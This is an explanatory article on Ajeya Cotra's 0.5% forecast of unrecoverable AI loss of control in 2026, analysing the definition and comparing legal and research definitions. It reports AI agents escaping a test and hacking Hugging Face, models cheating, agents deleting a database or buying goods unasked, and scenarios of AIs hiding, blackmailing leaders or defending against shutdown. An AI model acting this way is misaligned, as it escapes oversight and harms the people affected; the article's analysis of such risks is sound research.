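# Unrecoverable loss of control over AI as an event to forecast

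## The forecast of January 2026 and what it was about

Unrecoverable loss of control is a possible future event in which AI systems run under nobody's command and nobody can stop them. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave it a 0.5% probability of happening by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026. She published the forecast in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits.

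Cotra's forecast was about a population of AI systems that acts on its own, with no "human or organization" in control of it. The population would also have to be "robust against even highly-coordinated efforts by the US military" to wipe it out or take back control. A population here is a set of running AI systems, often copies of one or a few models, that act or persist together.

Cotra has worked on AI forecasting for years. At Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, she drafted a long report using a probabilistic model to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) covers the report. In 2024 she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme. By March 2026 she had moved to METR, where she now works on threat modelling and risk assessment for loss-of-control risks, according to her staff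 page, *Ajeya Cotra*.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. Its tests cover abilities that include breaking into computer systems, acquiring resources and speeding up AI research, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Donations pay for the work. METR accepts no fees from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR employs Cotra and produces a good deal of the public evidence on whether her event is getting closer.

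### Forecast events and resolution criteria

A forecast event is an outcome that someone describes in advance, with a deadline, so that people can later agree on whether it happened. The written rules for deciding this are its resolution criteria. They matter more in AI than in most fields because the usual terms are so loosely defined. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI risk, about a conference panel in New York. The moderator asked the ten panellists whether they expected artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, by 2030. About seven did. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they described something much milder than what they had just predicted.

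She proposes naming concrete milestones and arguing about those instead. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she estimated that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the exact definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Even a question about a plain quantity can go wrong. In a December 2024 survey by a team called Sage, Cotra predicted that AI companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $30.5 billion. Sage had given the 2024 starting point as about $4.5 billion, but a friend of Cotra's later looked into it and thought it should have been nearer $6.4 billion. Had she applied the same growth multiple to that figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion and missed by about half as much. She had also misread the question as asking for a full year's revenue instead of December's revenue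 times twelve, although she decided that this had not caused the error.

That question had a team to settle it. For the vaguer predictions in her January post, Cotra said she would rely on the best judgement of friends who understand current AI well. She defined the most extreme predictions, including loss of control, but didn't name anyone to judge them.

### The milestones in the January post

Cotra's list of predictions starts with ordinary ones and ends with the extreme ones. She first gave median forecasts for things that already had a trend, such as $110 billion of combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026. She then named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. For example, she thought AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a wedding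 for 100. She was about 80% sure of each of these ten predictions, so she expected about four in five to be right.

The four extreme milestones followed.

| Milestone | Probability by the end of 2026 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (Near) full automation of AI research | 10% | If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its technical progress would slow by less than 25% |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | 5% | An AI system achieves ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the world's leading expert, at similar cost and speed |
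| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% | AI systems, with the physical infrastructure that supports them, could survive and keep multiplying if every human died |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | 0.5% | An AI population under nobody's control that the US military could neither destroy nor recapture |

Cotra called the 25% threshold for full automation arbitrary. She pictured the milestone as human researchers setting broad goals that would take many person-years to reach, with teams of thousands of AI agents running the experiments on their own. In January she thought AI was nowhere near this, and that a company that fired its technical staff would more or less stop making progress.

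The name of the next milestone comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra's January version covers every domain, and her examples include physics, statecraft and inventing viruses. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she used a narrower version, limited to work a person could do remotely from a computer, and guessed that it would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

Self-sufficient AI is the most physical of the four. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra listed what AI systems would have to run without human help: mines, factories, chip plants, power stations and the robots to operate them. Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when that could happen, but both treat it as observable in principle.

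Cotra published such small numbers because, she wrote, some people act as though anyone who worries about AI must believe it is certain to kill everyone very soon. She wanted it on record that she thought "nothing too crazy is going to happen by the end of 2026". In the same passage, she called humanity utterly unprepared for the outcomes she considered unlikely.

### The route she thought most likely

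One sequence of events accounts for most of the 0.5%. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research completely around the middle of a year. They build better AI, which does the research faster and builds still better AI, in a feedback loop that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. Within months, this produces systems that outdo people at nearly everything. Those systems might be misaligned, meaning that their goals are not the ones their developers intended, and one of these goals might be to stay out of human control for good. Cotra suggested that they could then acquire an industrial base that needs no human labour and defend it with advanced weapons.

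The other milestones depend on much the same developments. Her main route to an AI better than every human expert also began with automated research in mid-2026. Her main route to self-sufficiency began with AI of about that level, which would quickly work out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers were then producing, or with other existing machinery. So the forecast depends heavily on whether research is automated, and on how early in the year.

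### Agents, weights, compute and misalignment

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. It consists of a trained model, usually of the kind behind chatbots, and software that lets the model repeatedly issue a command, read the result and choose the next step, for hours or days. Agents can also start other agents, give them instructions and leave them notes, so forecasters tend to think about whole populations of them.

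The model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. The weights are stored in computer files, which are easy to copy. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run one copy of the model or many thousands, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a company with an AI equal to its staff could add copies as fast as it could find machines to run them on. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper estimated that a laboratory's workforce could grow 100,000-fold, and thought that such a workforce, if it did AI research, could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

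Copying is also a security problem. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He fears that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance that it would leak or be stolen (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

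Compute means the chips that train and run AI systems, and the processing they supply. It limits how many copies of an AI can run at once, since each one needs hardware and power. The forecast also involves factories and mines because making chips requires specialised machines, other machines to build those, and raw materials. As long as people run that supply chain, an AI population depends on them for replacement parts. Cotra's route ends with an industrial base because that would remove this dependence.

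An AI can be misaligned without malice. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its agents were at hacking when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described what they did as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) sees a general pattern behind such cases. He argued in a series of lectures in November that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Cotra's route requires more than this, since an agent that cheats on a test may not have the goal of escaping human control for good.

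### Where the forecast stands in early December 2026

The window is still open, with a few weeks left. Nobody has publicly reported an AI population of the kind Cotra described.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known case of the year in which AI agents acted outside their developer's control. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice its own agents' part in it until well after the threat was over, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts it among the "significant loss of control events" already happening. That description is fair in everyday language, but the break-in was a long way from Cotra's event, because the agents did not survive even an ordinary response to a security breach, let alone a military one. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted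 AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Cotra studied the case at first hand as one of three contributors to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Some months before the break-in, METR had looked at the wider danger that agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This is reassuring about the spring but weaker evidence about December, because METR expected the plausible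 robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

On the first step of Cotra's route, AI research has sped up but is not fully automated. In March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for AI's programming skills already looked much too cautious. Other forecasters had told her that 10% for full automation seemed a bit high, but by March it felt about right to her again. In November, after looking at Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's own contribution explained most of the change. However, human researchers remained in charge and used the models largely as research assistants, according to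 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

So the mid-year automation in Cotra's main route did not happen on time at Anthropic. The assessment covers only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

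## What the definition requires, part by part

Cotra defined unrecoverable loss of control in a single sentence. For the event to have happened, four things must be true at once:

1. Population: some set of AI systems is running.
2. Autonomy: the systems operate without people directing them.
3. No controller: no human or organisation anywhere controls them.
4. Robustness: even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could neither destroy them nor bring them back under control.

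OpenAI's agents arguably met the first three parts for a few days in July, during the Hugging Face break-in, but they came nowhere near meeting the fourth. Cotra did not define "unrecoverable" separately, so in her forecast it means robustness. Most of the difficulty in applying the definition comes from judging robustness.

### A population that acts on its own

Cotra set no minimum size for the population. A handful of copies would qualify in principle, but they would be easy to destroy unless they were very well hidden. Real populations could be enormous, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gave an example in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined a model about as capable as a person working remotely, which took 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first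 number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the computing power used to train the model could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky had a model of around 2036 in mind, so the figure only illustrates the scale. With that much capacity to run copies, a partial victory over such a population might not last, because a few survivors could multiply again wherever they found hardware.

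The systems also have to be running, so weights on a forgotten disk are not a population in Cotra's sense. Stored weights still matter to anyone trying to destroy a population. If an attack stopped every running copy but missed a backup that some automatic process would later start up, the population would come back.

Cotra did not require the systems to be superhuman, hostile or misaligned, or to do any damage. She thought the most likely route involved misaligned AI, but a population of AI systems would also qualify if its developer had set it free on purpose and could no longer stop it.

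Autonomy is the easiest condition to meet. An ordinary programming agent that works through the night without asking for approval is autonomous in this sense. The condition excludes systems that stop as soon as a person stops giving instructions, but not systems that need people's help. In a New Year post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while relying on people for important physical work.

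Self-sufficiency and loss of control could therefore each happen without the other. A company might automate its mines, chip plants and power stations so thoroughly that its AIs would keep running if humanity died out, while its managers could still switch everything off. Or AIs might escape everyone's control but still need people to repair their power lines.

People disagree about how many human workers AI systems would need. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She asked whether an AI population might one day manage with a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them. Lee thought it would need far more, because mining, logging and cable repair involve so many small jobs around the world that somebody has to do on site. Cotra considers the number important for judging the danger,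 because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

Such people would be helping the population without controlling it, as would a landlord who unknowingly rents it a warehouse or a technician who fixes its servers for pay.

### Nobody in control

The requirement that no human or organisation controls the AIs excludes some of the outcomes that people fear most. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how one person could gain the help of millions of superintelligent AI systems in seizing power. The US military might well be unable to remove such a ruler. The coup would be a catastrophe, but it would not count as Cotra's event because a person would control the AIs.

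The definition also requires that everyone has lost control, not just the developer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. When thieves steal a model, for instance, the company loses control of that copy and the thieves gain it.

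The point about levels is harder to apply. Suppose a gang can tell its stolen agents whom to defraud but cannot stop them from copying themselves onto new machines. Cotra did not specify which of these kinds of control she meant. The most sensible test is probably whether anyone could make the population stop. By that test the gang has lost control, even if the agents still follow its orders about whom to defraud.

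Control that nobody uses is another borderline case. If agents are running in secret on a company's servers, the company isn't controlling them, but it could as soon as it found out. People could reasonably disagree about whether this meets the condition. The answer rarely changes whether the whole definition is met, because a population that a company could turn off is not robust.

The word "organization" also leaves a loophole. AIs might manage a company that owns the computers they run on. Under a literal reading of the definition, an organisation would then control the AI population, so the event could not have happened. Cotra presumably meant organisations run by people.

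### Robustness against the US military

Whether a rogue deployment is robust depends on how hard people try to shut it down. The small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible in early 2026 would have faced a much weaker effort than the one Cotra had in mind. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have survived a high-priority attempt by the company to shut them down, and a large rogue deployment could not have stayed hidden from an active company investigation.

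A company can revoke passwords, wipe machines and cut the power in its own buildings. Police, cloud providers and intelligence agencies can act beyond those buildings, and armed forces can seize or bomb sites, including sites abroad. A population of AIs could therefore become much more robust than anything METR found plausible and still fall far short of Cotra's event.

The population has to withstand both destruction and recapture. It would count as destroyed only if it could not grow back, so wiping out 99% of the copies might achieve very little. Recapture would mean people could once again make the systems stop.

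A truce would probably fall short of recapture. The danger might be much smaller if the AIs agreed to leave people alone, but nobody would control them if they stayed free to break the agreement. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, left out ways to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, while noting that they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. Cotra's wording allows these methods as long as their success would result in control.

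A population is robust if an attack on it would fail, even if no attack ever takes place. This makes the event hard to observe.

### Eight test cases

Each verdict in the table depends on whether the population would survive if the US government decided to end it and fully committed its armed forces. Cotra has not ruled on cases like these, and the word "interpretation" marks the verdicts that her wording does not settle.

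| Case | Is it unrecoverable loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run unnoticed inside an AI company | No | The company could shut them down once it looked for them. |
| An AI program spreads itself across hacked computers | Not by spreading alone (interpretation) | Perhaps nobody controls it, but it must also keep coming back after a military-led effort to remove it. |
| A criminal group runs stolen weights | No | The criminals control the AIs. The answer could change if they lost the ability to stop them. |
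| A nuclear-armed state shelters a population | Depends on the state's power over it (interpretation) | If the state could switch the AIs off, an organisation controls them. If it could not, the question is whether a US attack would get through. |
| AIs run an economy under nominal human authority | No, while an order to stop would work (interpretation) | Officials who could still switch the AIs off have control, even if they never use it. If the AIs would ignore the order, the question is whether force would work. |
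| AIs survive because they threaten retaliation | No, if an attack would succeed anyway (interpretation) | The threat keeps the military from trying. It does not make the attempt fail. |
| AIs persuade governments not to attack | No, if a later government could change its mind and win (interpretation) | The means of destroying the population still exist. |
| People could destroy the population only at ruinous cost to themselves | No, if people would be back in charge afterwards (interpretation) | A terrible price is still compatible with recovery. An attack that left the AIs better placed than people would not be a recovery. |

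The self-spreading program is the case most likely to mislead an observer. Spreading widely is easier than surviving, so a program could infect computers in a hundred countries, make headlines for weeks and still be eradicated. Investigators would also have many copies to study. Karnofsky described a quieter version that would worry him more, in which a single AI hacks enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and earns money through them. From outside, it might look like a few people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

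The economy case is difficult for a different reason, which is that people could lose control without any moment of escape. Chin and colleagues discuss earlier work on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and states drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources. Ministers could still sign orders. Whether the event had happened would depend on what the AIs did when an order went against them, and years might pass before anyone gave one.

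### Impossible to destroy, or too costly to destroy

The word "robust" is ambiguous, and the classification of the last three cases in the table depends on how we read it. On a strict reading, a population is robust only if the military would fail to destroy it however hard it tried. On a wider reading, a population is also robust if destroying it would cause so much harm that no sane government would do it.

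Cotra's wording favours the strict reading, because she wrote of robustness against efforts, and an effort cannot fail if nobody makes it. But the word "unrecoverable" in her name for the event favours the other reading. If no government will ever order the attack, people never regain control, and "unrecoverable" seems to describe their situation fairly.

Karnofsky thought AIs might well protect themselves in this way. In his scenario, they set up a headquarters, perhaps on land that legally belongs to human allies. They then acquire enough weapons and friends that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs would not need to be able to win a war, and people might remain unsure how dangerous the AIs were.

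Vermeer offers a way to distinguish a damaging recovery from no recovery at all. One option he considered was exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the resulting pulse would wreck the electronics an AI depends on. He argued that this would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first, while people would have crippled the computers, communications and power grids they needed to keep fighting.

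So the amount of damage doesn't determine whether people have recovered control. An attack that wiped out the AI population and left people poor and hungry but in charge would be a recovery. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put such cases in a separate category, "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain but perhaps only with heavy losses. An attack that left the AIs stronger relative to people would be a failure, even if it destroyed most of their hardware. The table uses this distinction.

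The definition does not clearly cover an attack that destroys both the AIs and human civilisation. Read literally, it would count the AI population as not robust, because the military would have destroyed it. But hardly anyone would call that a recovery, and Cotra probably did not mean to include such an attack among the military's efforts. A public forecast would need a resolution criterion that explicitly covers this case.

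The ambiguity probably makes little difference to her 0.5%. The superhuman AIs that dominate the forecast in Planned Obsolescence could probably beat the military outright, so they would meet both readings. The ambiguity would matter much more for a forecast about AIs of roughly human ability that had become part of hospitals, banks and power grids. Those AIs might be technically easy to destroy, but destroying them might still be ruinous. Two forecasters who disagreed only about the meaning of "robust" could give that event very different probabilities.

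### A military that is unwilling or deceived

An unwilling military and a deceived one look alike from the outside, because the AIs keep running in both cases. The two cases differ in what would happen if the government seriously tried to stop the AIs.

The AIs are robust if they have hidden themselves so well that a full search by the armed forces and intelligence agencies would miss them, because an attempt would then fail. They are also robust if they have broken into military networks and can disable weapons or send units to the wrong place. But they may only have arranged things so that nobody thinks of looking. Karnofsky gave the example of AIs that use a company's servers as their base while every outward sign suggests that they are working for the company. If one proper inspection would expose them, they have escaped only by luck so far and are not robust.

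Uncertainty could hold a government back even if nobody deceived it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need, especially for shaping an international response. A military that suspects a foreign government might strike the wrong target or wait for better evidence. Delay would give the AIs time to spread, but the military would fail in Cotra's sense only if the AIs would survive even after it had found them.

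The strict reading is least convincing when AIs rely on persuasion. If AIs talk one president out of an attack, the next president can still order it, so the AI population is safe for a few years at most and it makes sense to call the situation recoverable. But Karnofsky also considered AIs that use blackmail and other threats to win the cooperation of political leaders and of the heads of companies that run many AIs. If they could reliably prevent every future order to attack, no coordinated effort could ever start, and it would hardly matter that the missiles would have worked. In that extreme case it seems more sensible to count the population as robust, because its control over the decision to attack is itself a defence that the military cannot overcome.

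### Why one country's armed forces are the yardstick

Cotra did not explain why she chose the US military. It is an obvious choice for a test of strength because it is the most powerful armed force in the world, and many leading AI companies are American. Naming one institution also makes the question more definite than asking whether "humanity" could regain control. Although the definition names the military, engineers would handle most real incidents by turning the machines off.

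Oddly, this choice means the event could happen, by Cotra's wording, while people could still reverse it. An AI population on servers in several countries might survive anything the United States did alone and still be easy to destroy if those countries cooperated. Local police could close the data centres, and no one would have to bomb them or fight a host government first.

In his paper, Vermeer considered only options that the United States could carry out alone at short notice, and he concluded that these were risky and probably insufficient. He recommended that countries plan and coordinate before a crisis. For example, if the United States set off nuclear explosions above other countries without first convincing them of its intentions, it would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and even partner nations might retaliate.

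If all the major states acted together, the case of the nuclear-armed protector would mostly disappear, since the protector would be part of the effort. Fewer populations would be robust, so the probability of the event would be lower. Cooperation would reduce it a great deal where AIs survive by playing countries off against each other, but less where they have far better weapons than any country.

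It is also unclear whether Cotra's phrase "highly-coordinated" covers help from outside the armed forces. A military is much stronger against software if it can call on cloud companies, chip makers and allied governments. The phrase most naturally includes such help, since a highly coordinated effort would surely involve the companies that own the machines. Cotra left open whether it also includes rivals such as China.

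The US military, used as the standard, will also change, so the same rogue population might be robust against it in one year but not in another. Armed forces are likely to use more AI, which could help them find and destroy a rogue population but could also make them easier to sabotage. Karnofsky pointed out that the AIs "helping" humans might coordinate with the ones the humans were fighting.

### How long robustness must last

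Cotra's forecast closes at the end of 31 December 2026. Taken literally, it would cover a population that was robust at that moment even if people found a way to destroy it in February 2027, though the word "unrecoverable" suggests something more lasting.

A workable reading is that the AI population would survive a sustained campaign against it with the means available at the time, and that it has no foreseeable weakness that people could exploit by waiting. Requiring it to be safe forever would make the event impossible to confirm, because nobody can know what weapons people will have in 2040.

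A siege could work against AIs that depend on people, because chips fail and power stations need fuel and repairs. An armed force that could not break into a fortified data centre might surround it and stop the deliveries. A population of AIs that could hold out for only a month would not be robust against a siege, even if it could withstand an assault, and Cotra did not limit the military to assaults.

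This indirectly brings self-sufficiency back into the definition. Cotra did not require it, but an AI population could survive a siege of several years only if it could make and repair what it needed, or had a secure supply of people to do so. The number of human helpers therefore matters. The AIs would find it hard to prevent a blockade of tens of millions of workers across the world's supply chains, though such a blockade would also be ruinous for people. They could much more easily protect a few hundred workers inside a defended area.

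### Human extinction is a separate matter

Cotra's event does not require anyone to die or AI to take over the world. A population of AIs that sat in a well-defended bunker and studied mathematics would qualify, provided that nobody controlled it and the US military could not get at it. Cotra finds "takeover" confusing to forecast, partly because people disagree about what would count as one. In the New Year post, she also noted that a takeover need not involve extinction.

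AIs that still needed human labour would have a practical reason to keep people alive. Cotra argued that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, since otherwise they would also destroy themselves. So unrecoverable loss of control could happen years before AIs that wanted to survive could cause human extinction, and extinction might never follow. Stix and colleagues use a much more demanding standard for their most extreme category, "strict" loss of control, which covers maximally severe and permanent events such as the end of humanity.

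Extinction could also happen without Cotra's event. If a terrorist group used an AI it controlled to design a virus that killed everyone, there would have been no uncontrolled AI population before the deaths. The AI would have followed its users' instructions, and its servers would have stopped running some time after the people who maintained them died.

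## How laws, institutes and other researchers define loss of control

Cotra's definition is much narrower than most. Since about 2025, governments and research institutes have used the phrase "loss of control" in laws, safety codes and emergency plans, and in many of these it means something that could happen well before the event she defines, or that has already happened. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning. They found little help in the definitions used by older safety-critical industries. In the car industry, losing control can mean swerving off the driver's intended path, while in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

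The AI definitions differ mainly in how bad the outcome must be, whether recovery must be impossible, and whether the AIs must act against people. Cotra's definition doesn't require harm or hostility, but it does require that even the US military could not regain control. Several official definitions require harm, or a risk of it, but don't address recovery.

### How bad the outcome must be

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, sets one of the lowest thresholds for loss of control. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) quotes the full text, which also lists possible sources of such risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals modified.

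Read literally, the code's definition covers incidents that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding AI that deleted an entire database after its user had told it to change nothing. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the goods. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

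A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control even more broadly. It covers an AI system that breaks its designers' rules, works beyond the scope they intended, changes its safety constraints without permission or behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity. The harm condition seems to apply only to the last of these. If so, a chatbot that ignored one of its operator's rules would count as a loss of control.

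California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, though the law does not define "control". A loss of control that injured one person would qualify, but AIs that nobody could stop would not qualify under this heading if they had hurt no one.

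Other definitions refer to catastrophe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND, defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The word "potentially" means the definition includes near misses, which makes sense for emergency planners, who want to act before the damage is done. But it also leaves them without a clear trigger for acting, and the report found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for an emergency response either. The 2025 Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and elsewhere, describes AI systems outside anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks".

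Cotra is willing to count a harmless population as loss of control. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise said that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic. It compared loss of control to computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

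### Whether recovery must be impossible

The 2025 edition of Bengio's report defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Whether a path is clear depends partly on what people know. Engineers might see no path on Monday and find one by Friday, and it is unclear whether the days in between would count as a loss of control.

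The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced the phrase with the condition that regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". This explicitly includes situations that people could reverse, if doing so would be extremely costly, though the report gives no figure. A rogue population that the US military could defeat only by wrecking several countries' power grids would meet this condition, but it would not be Cotra's event, at least on the strict reading of "robust".

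The EU code and the Shanghai statement have no such condition. A model that nobody could shut down for one afternoon would satisfy the code's wording. At the other extreme, the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 set of policy proposals, describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". That is stricter than Cotra's test, which covers only the efforts of one country's armed forces.

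A British bill comes closest to using her measure. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the technology. Press reports, including one by Common Dreams that credits Time magazine, say it targets a system that "could disempower state authorities". The draft's own definition is more specific, covering an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

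The bill covers what a system could do, so it would ban even a superintelligence that obeyed its developer and never left the data centre. Cotra's event requires that the system has actually left everyone's control. The actions the bill lists also vary widely in difficulty, since circumventing the police is far easier than neutralising an army.

Under ControlAI's draft, an AI can have a dangerous skill "independently" even if people supply it with resources, give it access or carry out its instructions, as long as they do not meaningfully direct the steps that matter. Anyone writing resolution criteria for Cotra's forecast could use the same test to separate people who help a rogue population from people who control it.

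The bill will probably not become law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely do. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that this one lacked government backing before its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

### Whether AIs must act against people

People can lose control without any resistance from the AI, which the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called passive loss of control. People hand important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing those decisions, because they are too fast or complex to follow or because people trust the systems. Competition makes this worse, since a company or government that checks everything may fall behind one that does not. In active loss of control, the systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing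 or making themselves hard to shut down.

The report also distinguished active cases that someone intended from those that nobody intended. One person with a capable enough AI might be able to cede control to it permanently by telling it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. The AI would be following orders, but the result could still be Cotra's event.

The 2026 edition kept the distinction between passive and active loss of control but moved the passive kind to a footnote, and its chapter on the subject covers only the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly defines loss of control broadly, as developers' inability to reliably predict or steer a system, but assesses the evidence only for AIs that seek power without anyone having intended it. Its definition would also include an AI that is merely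 erratic.

| Definition | How bad must the outcome be? | Must recovery be impossible? | Must the AIs act against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No minimum | Yes, for the US military | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025 edition) | No minimum | There must be no clear path to it | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No stated minimum | Impossible or extremely costly | Yes, in the cases the chapter discusses |
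| EU code of practice | Significant impact on the EU market, if read as a systemic risk | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Death or bodily injury | No | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Potentially catastrophic | No | No |
| Shanghai statement | Catastrophic and existential risks | Not stated | No |
| ControlAI's bill | The system could seriously damage British security | No | No, the ability is enough |

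### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues responded to the disagreement by grading events. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

They graded the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm it has set in motion. This gave three degrees:

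- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage. The figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which used $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and the researchers adjusted it for inflation. They do not think events below this limit deserve to be called loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell here, including engineered pandemics, a large war and attacks on critical infrastructure.
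- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios fell here, and all of them ended in human extinction.

The researchers converted damage of D dollars into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). Damage of $550 trillion scores 100, the limit of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds nearly 7 points. The researchers chose $550 trillion as the top of the scale for illustration, because they found no accepted price for an existential catastrophe. They also warned that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 scenarios because it is unusually easy to quantify.

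The researchers could not put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same estimate for persistence and severity, which they thought were roughly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. All 12 therefore lie on a diagonal line. A population of AIs that nobody could stop but that did little damage would combine very high persistence with low severity, and none of the scheme's three degrees fits that combination. This gap may not matter much in practice if AIs that can withstand an army are unlikely to stay harmless, but it means that nobody can translate Cotra's 0.5% into a probability of strict, or even bounded, loss of control.

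### A scheme for emergency planners

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts cases by how responders should handle them. Using the wording of Bengio's 2026 report, he first separates situations where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. No response plan can help with the first group, so only work done in advance is useful there.

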